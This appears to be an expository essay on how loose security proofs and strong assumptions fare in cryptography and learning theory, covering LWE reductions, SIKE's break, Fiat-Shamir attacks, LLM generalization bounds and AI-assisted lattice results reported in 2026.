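Both of these proofs need the random oracle. Avoiding it can make the bound much looser, as in identity-based encryption, where a person's name or email address serves as the public key. Dan Boneh and Xavier Boyen designed such a scheme without random oracles, but their main proof covers only attackers who name their victim before seeing the system's public parameters. To cover other attackers, the reduction guesses the victim's 256-bit hashed identity, which loosens the bound by a factor of $2^{256}$.

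Chatterjee and colleagues calculated that making up for this at 128 bits of security would require a prime used in the scheme to grow from 256 bits to about 3,300. An earlier scheme by Boneh and Matthew Franklin uses random oracles. If one also accepts a somewhat stronger hardness assumption, its gap can be as small as the number of users' keys the attacker obtains. The proof then loses about 20 bits against an attacker with a million keys.

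### The Blum–Blum–Shub generator

The Blum–Blum–Shub generator produces pseudorandom bits, and its security rests on a well-studied assumption, the hardness of factoring. It starts with a secret number and repeatedly squares it modulo $N$, a product of two large primes. After each squaring it outputs the last $j$ bits. For example, with $N = 77$, $j = 1$ and a starting value of 4, the squares are 16, 25, 9 and 4, so the output is 0, 1, 1 and 0.

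Anyone who can distinguish the output from random bits can factor $N$, but the reduction is far from tight. *A Survey of Results on the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Number Generator* gives a concrete version of the theorem. If factoring an $n$-bit modulus takes $L(n)$ clock cycles, the generator is secure against attackers who run for at most

$$\frac{L(n)}{36\,n \log_2 n}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{(2^j-1)M}\right)^2$$

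cycles, minus a further term that only reduces the guarantee. Here $M$ is the number of outputs and $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's advantage over guessing.

The survey reports a recommendation to use a 6,800-bit modulus and output five bits per squaring when $M = 2^{20}$, $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and attackers are limited to $2^{100}$ cycles. With these settings, the squared factor alone accounts for a loss of about 52 bits. The table shows the formula's results for several modulus sizes, leaving out the subtracted term.

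| Modulus | Estimated cost of factoring it | Most the proof could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 768 bits | $2^{68}$ cycles | a quarter of a cycle |
| 1,024 bits | $2^{78}$ cycles | $2^{8}$ cycles |
| 3,072 bits | $2^{130}$ cycles | $2^{58}$ cycles |
| 6,800 bits | $2^{185}$ cycles | $2^{111}$ cycles |

A 3,072-bit modulus is the usual choice for 128 bits of security against factoring. At that size, the proof would guarantee at most 58 bits for this generator. At 768 bits, it rules out only attacks that finish within a quarter of a clock cycle, which no attack can do. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes drew attention to this problem in 2006, using an older and even looser proof. Their calculation shows that the proof gives no reason to trust the generator at 768 bits. It doesn't show that the generator is insecure at that size, and nobody has found an attack faster than factoring.

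### Regev's reduction with numbers in it

Regev's theorem, the main theoretical support for learning with errors (LWE), turns an LWE solver into a quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in any lattice.

Chatterjee and colleagues counted how often the quantum algorithm has to run the LWE solver. The count is proportional to $n^{11+c+d_1+2d_2}$, where $n$ is the dimension, $n^c$ is the number of samples the solver receives, $1/n^{d_1}$ is the share of secrets on which it works, and $1/n^{d_2}$ is its advantage over guessing. They took $n = 1024$ and $c = 1$, and for 128-bit security they set $d_1$ and $d_2$ to 12.8 each, because $1024^{-12.8}$ is $2^{-128}$. The exponent is then 50.4, so the algorithm has to run the solver about $2^{504}$ times.

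The fastest known quantum algorithm for finding a shortest lattice vector takes about $2^{293}$ steps in dimension 1024. Even if someone could break LWE in a single step, Regev's reduction would yield a lattice algorithm that takes $2^{504}$ steps, which is much slower, so the theorem does not rule out any attack at this size.

Later work has made little difference to this. *Verifying Solutions to LWE with Implications for Concrete Security* (Sarkar and Singha, 2019) analyses the statistical test the reduction uses to check possible secrets, and derives an upper bound on the gap. *Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions* (Gärtner, 2023) makes the reduction more efficient, then calculates the dimension a cryptosystem needs for the theorem to support 128 bits of security. Its parameter table gives 39,419, although its introduction gives about 35,800. Typical LWE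 schemes use a dimension of about 1,000.

The tightness gap accounts for only part of this difference. If one ignores the reduction's running time, the required dimension is still about 9,400. The theorem also loses strength because the vectors the reduction finds may be about $2^{50}$ times longer than the shortest possible ones, and finding such long vectors is a much easier problem.

### Why capacity bounds are vacuous for neural networks

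In learning theory, a generalization bound limits how much worse a model does on new examples than on its training examples. The simplest bounds depend on capacity, meaning how many different models the learner could have produced.

For one model chosen in advance, the probability that its error on $m$ random examples understates its true error by more than $g$ is at most $e^{-2mg^2}$. If the learner chooses among $K$ models, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most $K$ times as large. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is therefore at most

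$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

for all of the models at once.

A network with a million 16-bit parameters is one of $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks, so $\ln K$ is about 11 million. If it is trained on 50,000 images, the bound is about 10.5. Its error rate on new images is thus at most 1,050 percentage points higher than on the training images, which is vacuous. Bounds based on more refined measures of capacity, such as the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, are usually vacuous too. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes this largely to the huge number of parameters in modern models.

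In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that better proofs of the same kind would not help. They trained ordinary image classifiers on images with random labels, and the networks learned the training labels almost perfectly. With ten classes, such a network is wrong about 90% of the time on new random labels. A capacity bound holds for every distribution of data, including this one, so for these networks it must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points between training error and test error. It must then allow the same gap when the labels are real. The bound is loose because it assumes so little about the data.

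Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter went further in 2019 by considering only the networks that training tends to produce. In one of their examples, a network learns to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lies on, and it does well on new points. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The resulting dataset looks like an ordinary random sample, but the network gets almost all of it wrong. Any bound that must hold for all such networks and all typical samples is therefore nearly vacuous, even though the network generalizes well.

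### Paying only for the model that training finds

A different kind of bound depends on the trained model itself. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives every possible model $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Each model then receives a share $\delta P(h)$ of the permitted failure probability, and the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

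With equal weights, the bound reduces to the capacity bound. If models that compress to shorter files get larger weights, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is roughly 0.69 times the length of the compressed file in bits. With 50,000 examples, the penalty stays below 10 percentage points if the trained model compresses to about 1,400 bits. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to probability distributions over models (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct").

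The bound holds for any prior chosen independently of the training data, so the prior is not an assumption about the world. A poor prior only makes the bound looser. Choosing a better one can therefore tighten the bound without a stronger assumption, which is one way around the usual tradeoff between assumption strength and result strength.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach in 2017 to obtain non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with far more parameters than training examples. Their networks classified handwritten digits into two groups. The error bound was several times the measured error, but well below the 50% that guessing would give. The bound applied to a network with weights drawn at random around a trained solution, not to the original network. In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues used compression to obtain a bound for a network trained on ImageNet, a much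 harder image dataset, but that bound was only slightly better than guessing.

### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure its loss as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. They call an upper bound on this loss vacuous if it is no lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability.

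The first non-vacuous bounds for language models counted whole documents as examples. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these bounds covered only heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. The bounds therefore gave little information about the models people used.

Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so the standard proof does not apply, but a related inequality for dependent sequences does. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bits per parameter takes up 140 billion bits. With their dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the penalty is about 0.2 times the range of possible losses. This was small enough to give non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, with no change to how they were trained.

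The guarantee covers the average loss on new next tokens drawn for contexts in the training data, but not the loss on new contexts, such as a question that no one had asked before. Lotfi and colleagues reply that this average loss is still informative. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened this type of bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. In an example with typical values, the training loss is about 2 and the loss on redrawn tokens is at most about 1.8 higher. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11. In terms of probability, the model typically gives the correct token 13.5% in training and is guaranteed to give it at least about 2.2% on redrawn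 tokens, compared with 0.002% for guessing. The guarantee applies to a version of the model with rounded parameters and slightly smoothed predictions.

Some non-vacuous bounds are only slightly better than guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of features active inside a model rather than by its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing and 7.37 for the measured loss. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 and becomes vacuous. The margin over guessing is wider for the larger Gemma-2B, with a bound of 13.60 bits against 17.97 for guessing.

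Bounds on accuracy are easier to interpret. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied training that rewards a model for answers a program can check. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, and counted only the change that training made to it. With 456,285 mathematics training problems, that change must compress to about a kilobyte to keep the penalty to 7 to 8 percentage points.

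To get such a small change, they first trained a teacher model without this restriction, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. Their bounds hold with 95% confidence and lie within 6 to 11 percentage points of the student's measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The bounds are 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, so the student must have learned something that carries over to new problems.

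These bounds cover only the student, which keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance. They also apply only to problems from the same distribution as the training problems. The proof assumes that the original model was fixed before the problems were drawn. If the model had seen some of these public problems in its earlier training, this assumption would fail and the theorem would not apply as stated.

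### What loose theorems can still do

Defenders of loose theorems argue that a proof can rule out a whole class of failures even if its numbers are useless. Gärtner quotes Micciancio and Regev, who wrote that a worst-case reduction "assures us that there are no fundamental flaws in the design". They considered choosing parameters from the reduction overly conservative.

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based their knapsack cryptosystem on an NP-hard problem, meaning that an efficient algorithm for every instance would give one for every NP problem. But the system's keys turned out to be easy instances, and attackers broke it within a few years. Regev's theorem rules out this kind of flaw in LWE, provided that the underlying lattice problem is hard for quantum computers in the worst case. This is an advantage, but the theorem only covers the behaviour for large $n$ and doesn't establish security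 at any particular size.

Loose theorems can also guide design. Regev's proof works only if the random errors in LWE are larger than about $2\sqrt{n}$. Six years later, Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge found a much faster attack on LWE with errors well below that size. Designers who had followed the condition were protected from this attack before anyone knew about it, even though the theorem's numerical guarantee was vacuous at practical sizes.

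In learning theory, a bound can show which quantities matter. The bound of Finzi and colleagues depends mainly on the number of parameters per training token, the variation in the loss and the damage done by rounding the parameters. If developers allocate computing power optimally, the first stays about the same as models grow, while the other two shrink. The bound therefore predicts that larger models should have a smaller gap between training and test loss, and all the quantities in the bound can be measured. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly useful bound for training on several tasks. It depends on how compactly one can encode all the task models together, which suggests that learning one task should help with others that share its structure.

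However, such explanations are weaker evidence than they appear. An upper bound can shrink for reasons unrelated to the true difference, especially if the bound is many times larger than the difference. The proof does not establish whether the two rise and fall together, so that has to be tested empirically.

### How loose theorems mislead

Critics worry less about the theorems than about how people use them. Chatterjee and colleagues knew of no protocol that had been standardized or deployed with parameters large enough to make up for a tightness gap. Designers cite the proof as a reason to trust the scheme, then choose key sizes as if the proof were tight.

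HMAC, a widely used method of authenticating messages with a hash function and a secret key, illustrates the risk. Some applications also use it to derive new keys, which requires its output to look random. The proven security of this use shrinks by a factor that grows with the number of queries, the length of the messages and the number of users. With $2^{30}$ queries, messages of up to $2^{25}$ blocks and $2^{25}$ users, the loss is 80 bits, which leaves 48 bits of security for HMAC with the hash function MD5 and 80 bits with SHA-1. Krzysztof Pietrzak then found an attack on a close relative of HMAC which shows that the loss from queries and message length is unavoidable in general, so the gap reflected a real weakness and not just a clumsy proof.

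Such a theorem is easy to misread, as an earlier HMAC proof shows. In 2006 Mihir Bellare calculated that the MD5 version was secure for up to about $2^{44}$ queries, with messages of up to $2^{20}$ blocks. To strengthen the result, his proof covered attackers who start with a precomputed hint. This required a stronger assumption, that the hash function also resists such attackers, and simple attacks with a hint are much more effective. Correcting the calculation to account for these attacks reduced the guarantee to at most $2^{22}$ queries.

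A loose theorem may also distort comparisons between schemes. NTRU, a lattice cryptosystem from 1996, is faster than schemes based on LWE but has no comparable worst-case reduction, and theorists have often ranked it lower for this reason. Gärtner rejects this argument, as do Chatterjee and colleagues, because the reduction gives no guarantee at the sizes people use. Gärtner adds that the theorem may have discouraged researchers from looking for attacks on LWE that do not use lattices. If so, the record of failed attacks is weaker evidence of LWE's security than it seems.

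Cryptographers often avoid a gap by introducing a new assumption, but Koblitz and Menezes criticize both the gaps and the elaborate assumptions that replace them. Longer keys can offset a gap, since its size is known, whereas there is no agreed estimate of the risk that a new assumption is false.

In learning theory, testing the model on fresh examples is a simpler alternative to a loose bound. The compression penalty disappears if nobody used the test examples to choose the model, as Zhu and colleagues note in their discussion of data from other distributions. With 4,096 fresh problems and 95% confidence, the true accuracy is at most 1.9 percentage points below the measured accuracy. This guarantee is several times tighter than their bounds, works for the teacher as well as the student, and requires no compression. The test is better for a developer who only wants to know how accurate a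 model is, unless fresh examples are scarce. The generalization bound is more useful for explaining why the model does well on new problems, though neither method covers problems from a different distribution.

### Deciding whether a gap matters

The size of a gap alone does not show whether it is dangerous. Pietrzak's attack showed that one part of the HMAC gap is. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that the gap for the Boneh–Franklin encryption scheme is not. That gap comes from attackers who obtain other users' keys, but an attacker can generate convincing imitations of such keys without help, so the real ones should be of no use. This argument is informal, because the imitations do not match the users' real public values, but it gives a specific reason to ignore the gap.

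Nobody has an argument of this kind for LWE, or an attack that exploits its gap. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that designers who need to protect secrets for decades should choose parameters large enough for the theorem to apply, since speed matters less to them. By Gärtner's figures, this would mean raising the dimension from 1,024 to 39,419, which multiplies the number of entries in an $n \times n$ matrix by about 1,500. Gärtner considers the resulting system far too inefficient for most uses.

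## What happened in cryptography when strong assumptions failed?

Past failures are some of the best evidence of how risky relying on a new assumption is. Cryptographers made several strong assumptions to get smaller keys or new functionality, and attackers later showed which were wrong and how much of the work built on them could be saved.

### Multilinear maps

In ordinary key exchange, two people each publish one value and can then compute a shared secret. In 2000 Antoine Joux extended this to three people with a pairing, a function that computes $h^{ab}$ from $g^a$ and $g^b$ without revealing $a$ or $b$. A multilinear map would combine many hidden exponents, so a large group could agree on a secret after each member published one message. Dan Boneh and Alice Silverberg described this use in 2003, but nobody knew how to build such a map.

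Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi proposed a candidate multilinear map built on lattices in 2013, and another team soon proposed one built on integers. Garg, Gentry, Halevi and several coauthors used multilinear maps in the first candidate construction of indistinguishability obfuscation. No proof tied the security of these maps to the hardness of an older problem. The designers assumed that certain problems were hard for their own encodings, which is close to assuming that the scheme itself is secure.

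To make the maps usable for key exchange, the designers had to publish encodings of zero and a test that recognizes zero. The test leaked information about the secrets. In 2015 Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues recovered all the secret parameters of the integer version, and by 2016 Yupu Hu and Huiwen Jia had broken key exchange with the lattice version. Attackers also broke an attempted repair.

Cryptographers later found a way to reach the same goals without the failed assumption. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed obfuscation from several assumptions that other cryptographers had studied for other purposes. Obfuscation also makes one-message key exchange possible for large groups. But the construction is far too slow to use, and its proof needs all of the assumptions to hold. A large quantum computer could break one of them, which concerns pairings.

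### SIKE

SIKE was a key-exchange scheme meant to resist quantum computers. It used isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves that preserve the addition of points. Finding an isogeny between two given curves of a certain type seems hard even for a quantum computer.

David Jao and Luca De Feo's 2011 design needed a stronger assumption. Each party also had to publish where its secret isogeny sends certain points, because otherwise the two parties could not compute the same key. Jao and De Feo therefore assumed that the isogeny is hard to find even for someone who knows where it sends those points.

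In return, users got very small keys. At the lowest security level, a SIKE public key took 330 bytes, or 197 compressed, compared with 800 for the lattice scheme that NIST, the US standards agency, later standardized at the same level. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in its competition for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the published points to recover a secret key at the lowest security level in about an hour on one core of an ordinary computer. Their attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before the scheme existed. Damien Robert soon showed that the problem takes only polynomial time, so longer keys could not make the scheme secure.

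There had been a warning. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that the extra points made some unusual variants of the scheme easy to break.

The attack depended on exactly what the stronger assumption had added, so it did not break the weaker one. The general isogeny problem still has no known efficient solution. The signature scheme SQIsign relies on the hardness of a problem of this kind, and its recent versions use the mathematics of the attack to run faster.

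### Proofs that replace a random oracle with a hash function

In many interactive proofs, the verifier sends random challenges that the prover cannot predict. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing each challenge with a hash of the messages so far. The prover can then write the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it. Digital signatures use this method, as do blockchains that verify large computations with short proofs.

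The Fiat-Shamir transform makes an interactive proof non-interactive by replacing the verifier's random challenges with the outputs of a hash function. The usual security argument treats the hash function as a random oracle, which no real hash function is. *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm, Revisited* showed that, for many well-studied interactive proofs, no black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can prove the transformed version sound.

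For a long time, the known failures involved protocols that researchers had designed to fail. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a standard type of proof system, which certifies that a program produced a given output. For any choice of hash function, they could construct a program and a proof of a false output that the system would accept. They could also rewrite any program so that it behaved as before but allowed false proofs. The soundness of such a system therefore depends on the program's code as well as its behavior.

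The attack works because the program can compute the hash function itself. This is impossible in the random oracle model because no program can contain a random oracle. This attack fails if users are limited to programs too simple to compute the hash function.

Cryptographers disagreed about how much this mattered. In Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies*, Eylon Yogev said he believed thieves could easily use the attack to steal money, and Ran Canetti suggested rethinking other results "we think we've proven". Matthew Green, in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), called the idealized models "bogus" and noted that they sometimes inspire confidence in totally insecure schemes. The result weakens Koblitz and Menezes's 2019 defence that all known counterexamples were contrived, because the protocol in the new attack is natural, although the program is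 still unusual.

The attack does not work against ordinary signatures, where no attacker can supply a program. Some uses of the method don't need a random oracle. In 2019 Chris Peikert and Sina Shiehian used a specially designed hash function to build one important kind of non-interactive proof, assuming only that learning with errors (LWE) is hard.

### Structured and unstructured lattices

The most recent case concerns lattices. LWE uses a large matrix of random numbers, and lattice cryptographers call it unstructured because the numbers follow no pattern. ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard that NIST published in 2024, uses module lattices, whose matrices consist of square blocks in which the first row determines all the others.

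For example, if the first row of a block of size 4 is 5, 2, 7, 1, the remaining rows are:

- −1, 5, 2, 7
- −7, −1, 5, 2
- −2, −7, −1, 5

Each row is the previous row shifted one step to the right, and the number that drops off the end returns at the front with its sign reversed. The size of a block is called its degree, and the number of blocks along each side of the matrix is called the rank. ML-KEM always uses degree 256, with rank 2, 3 or 4 depending on the security level.

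This structure makes the arithmetic faster and the keys smaller. In ML-KEM, one product of blocks gives 256 numbers, each of which can hide one bit of a message. In FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured matrices, one product of vectors gives a single number, so its users need eight secret vectors each to get 64 numbers.

| Designed to be as hard to break as | ML-KEM public key | FrodoKEM public key | Ratio |
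|---|---|---|---|
| AES with a 128-bit key | 800 bytes | 9,616 bytes | 12 |
| AES with a 192-bit key | 1,184 bytes | 15,632 bytes | 13 |
| AES with a 256-bit key | 1,568 bytes | 21,520 bytes | 14 |

ML-KEM relies on a stronger assumption than the hardness of unstructured LWE. Anyone who could solve unstructured LWE could also solve the structured problem behind ML-KEM, given enough blocks of it, by keeping only one row from each block. Those rows would be independent and random, as in an unstructured problem, so the same method would work on them. Nobody knows a reduction in the other direction that works at the same sizes.

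### The results of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased version of its AI model Claude. One paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of the problem behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). All four came with proofs in Lean.

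Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. A new panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its assessment on the same day as the papers.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

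$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $n$ is the degree, $k$ is the rank and $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, the time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it is a power of $n$ whose exponent grows only as fast as $\log n$. The simplest such formula is $n^{\log_2 n}$, which rises from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$ when $n$ doubles from 256 to 512. An attack that takes $2^n$ steps would go from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$.

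The new attack requires much more computation than the simplest formula suggests. CIRG optimized it with the help of AI models and found that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far from feasible. The new attack outperforms them only at much larger degrees. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and increase security by raising the rank, which makes the new attack require more operations.

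In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) adds that a third signature design, FN-DSA, also uses lattices of this type, with degrees of 512 or 1,024. He recommends reassessing the strength of all three but sees no reason for users to change anything yet. People who rush to replace keys may make mistakes that expose more data than the new attack could.

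In the same research, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack for conventional computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or not. CIRG considers this, together with the companion papers, "meaningful evidence" for the security of unstructured systems against quantum computers.

CIRG also mentions attacks on structured lattices that run on conventional computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks show how the failure of one assumption can weaken another, because they use OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

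Before the papers appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had taken a harsher view. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalled asking people in 2022 why they would not accept larger keys for a less structured problem ("why dance on the ledge?") and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him. In an update added after publication, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he said that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the cost of a higher rank.

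Convenience is part of the answer to his question. A 1,184-byte ML-KEM key fits into one ordinary internet packet, while the corresponding FrodoKEM key needs about 11. Martin reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare. Larger keys might have slowed adoption, and traffic with no quantum-resistant protection is at greater risk than traffic that uses ML-KEM. But this argument applies more to web browsing than to archives or state secrets, where a few extra kilobytes make almost no difference. Germany's federal cybersecurity office already recommended FrodoKEM as a conservative choice.

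### The review group's advice

CIRG recommends continuing the migration to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Cloudflare (2026) drew a similar conclusion and brought its migration deadline forward from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI.

The group also advises users to choose the highest security level that each application can support, and it encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes. In a typical hybrid, the two sides exchange one secret with each scheme and hash the secrets together to get the final key, so an attacker must break both schemes to learn the key. The security of a hybrid therefore depends on the assumption "A or B", which is weaker than either assumption alone. The proof for obfuscation, by contrast, requires "A and B and C".

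Browsers usually combine ML-KEM with X25519, an elliptic-curve method whose public key adds only 32 bytes. If someone breaks ML-KEM on a conventional computer, X25519 will still protect the traffic. Against a large quantum computer, X25519 offers no protection, so the hybrid is only as secure as ML-KEM. Google and Cloudflare also always paired SIKE with X25519 when they tested it on real browser connections in 2019, so the 2022 attack on SIKE did not expose that traffic.

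Hybrids help most when the two assumptions are incomparable. If A implies B, then "A or B" is equivalent to B. For instance, a hybrid of ML-KEM and FrodoKEM gains little over FrodoKEM alone, because a general method for solving unstructured LWE would probably break both. CIRG asks for hybrids with different mathematical foundations. ML-KEM could be paired with HQC, which NIST has chosen as a backup and which relies on error-correcting codes, but HQC's codes also have a repeating structure. Classic McEliece uses codes without such a visible pattern and follows a design from 1978, but its smallest public key is 261,120 bytes.

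CIRG's remaining advice is to design systems so that operators can quickly replace any one scheme, and to standardize more schemes with different designs, "even at some cost in efficiency". Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* (2026) also argues for being able to combine and switch methods, especially in embedded devices.

### Asymptotic failure and practical failure

An attack can change how the work needed to break a scheme grows without affecting any scheme in use. It can also weaken a specific scheme without changing the kind of growth, as happened in July 2026 with HAWK, a candidate signature scheme that uses a different problem on module lattices. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) credits the attack to the model Claude Mythos Preview. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026)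 that the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. Cutting 128 bits to 64 would reduce the work of an attack by a factor of about 18 quintillion.

| Target | How the cost of the new attack grows | Effect at realistic sizes |
|---|---|---|
| SIKE | Polynomially, on a conventional computer | About an hour at the lowest security level |
| HAWK | Exponentially, as before | About half the bits of security lost |
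| ML-KEM | Quasi-polynomially in the degree, on a quantum computer | None so far, since older attacks are cheaper |
| RSA | Polynomially, on a quantum computer | Broken once a large enough quantum computer exists |
| 3-SAT (under ETH) | Slower than exponentially | None, since the algorithm tries every setting |

An asymptotic failure still matters, because it removes a reason to think that better attacks are impossible. CIRG expects improvements to Anthropic's algorithm in the near future but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. The first version of an algorithm is a poor guide to how well later ones will perform. For example, the threshold of $2^{131071}$ for OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm comes from a version in the paper's appendix. Szeider found that the main version tries every setting of the variables whenever there are fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$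 of them, which is a far higher threshold.

A designer can respond to a failure like HAWK's by doubling the relevant security parameter, which makes the scheme slower and larger, but larger parameters would not have saved SIKE. For ML-KEM, the sensible response depends on how long the data must stay secret, because someone can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it decades later, after the attack has improved.

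### Do stronger assumptions fail more often?

Some strong assumptions have held up. The strong RSA assumption dates from 1997, and nobody has found a general way to break it faster than by factoring. Well-chosen versions of NTRU, which uses structured lattices, also remain unbroken.

Some simple assumptions have failed. The assumption that factoring is hard is easy to state, independent of any scheme and easy to test by Naor's standard. But in 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for factoring and for the discrete logarithm problem behind Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Both problems reduce to finding the period of a function, which quantum computers do well. ETH is also easy to state, but a problem that is simple to state can still have a lot of exploitable structure.

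The plain LWE assumption, however, survived a direct challenge in the summer of 2026. Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, announced a method that would have solved a range of lattice problems, including unstructured ones. fprox, in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, points to a refutation of the algorithm.

In pairs of assumptions like those behind SIKE and the module lattices, the stronger assumption fails first by definition, but history shows that the gap between the two can be large in practice. After the attack on SIKE, the general isogeny problem was still unbroken and still useful. The cases also suggest looking for weaknesses in whatever the stronger assumption adds, such as SIKE's published points or the repeated rows of a module lattice. An alignment theorist who strengthens an assumption about a model can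 likewise test the addition first.

We can't tell from the record how often strong assumptions fail. Nobody has a complete list of the assumptions cryptographers have proposed, and an obscure one may be false without anyone having checked. SIKE, by contrast, was an attractive target because it was a candidate for a standard and Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize for breaking a small version. Intelligence agencies may also know of attacks they have not published.

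Strong and weak assumptions are also hard to compare because people use them for different purposes. Designers of multilinear maps, for example, wanted something that no established assumption was known to provide. If ambitious projects tend to fail more often, the assumptions made for them will have a worse record even if the strength of those assumptions is not the cause.

### What survival is worth when AI looks for attacks

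The integer version of multilinear maps lasted two years, and SIKE's assumption lasted 11. Shor's algorithm came 17 years after RSA, and ETH lasted 27 years. These cases show no clear age after which an assumption is safe. An assumption's age was only ever a rough measure of how much skilled effort had gone into attacking it, and AI has made it a worse one. Aaronson describes the present as a time when "decades of mathematical research happen in weeks".

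A simple calculation shows how this changes the value of a long record. Laplace's rule of succession is a way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If an assumption has survived $n$ years of effort, the rule puts the chance that it fails during the next $m$ years of similar effort at

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

LWE has survived for 21 years, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/23 chance, or about 4%, that it will fail in the next year at the ordinary pace of effort. If AI fits ten years' worth of past effort into that year, the chance rises to 10/32, or about 31%. If LWE survives that too, its record will be equivalent to 31 years, and the chance of failure per ordinary year of effort will drop to about 3%. The exact figures mean little, because the rule treats all effort as alike and ignores everything else known about LWE. Still, AI makes past survival less reassuring,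 while also allowing new evidence for an assumption to accumulate much faster.

Failed attacks support an assumption only if outsiders know about them. If laboratories publish only their successes, outsiders cannot tell whether an assumption resisted many serious attempts or nobody tried to break it. CIRG therefore asks AI laboratories to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic's negative findings on unstructured lattices are an early example of such reporting, and a detailed account of the search would make them stronger evidence.

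AI may also make assumptions more likely to fail together. The attack on HAWK and the November algorithm appeared four months apart, and both exploited the structure of power-of-two cyclotomic rings, a family of number systems. Once a model has learned to exploit one kind of structure, its developers can quickly use it against every other scheme with that structure. A long list of separately named assumptions may then offer less protection than it seems to.

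## What does learning theory gain by assuming more about the data, and can the assumption be tested?

Learning theorists make assumptions about data, so they can calculate how many examples or how much computing time an assumption saves. Sometimes they can also check the assumption against the data before relying on it. Cryptographers, by contrast, learn how safe an assumption is mainly by trying to break it.

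### No free lunch

A learner that assumes nothing cannot generalize. Suppose each input has ten yes-or-no features, which allows 1,024 inputs, and the learner has seen the labels of 1,000 of them. There are about 16.8 million ways to label the other 24. Any prediction for an unseen input is right in exactly half of these labelings, so the learner averages 12 correct answers out of 24.

In 1996, David Wolpert proved a general version of this, the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning. In the version stated in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is exactly 50% when averaged over all problems with two labels.

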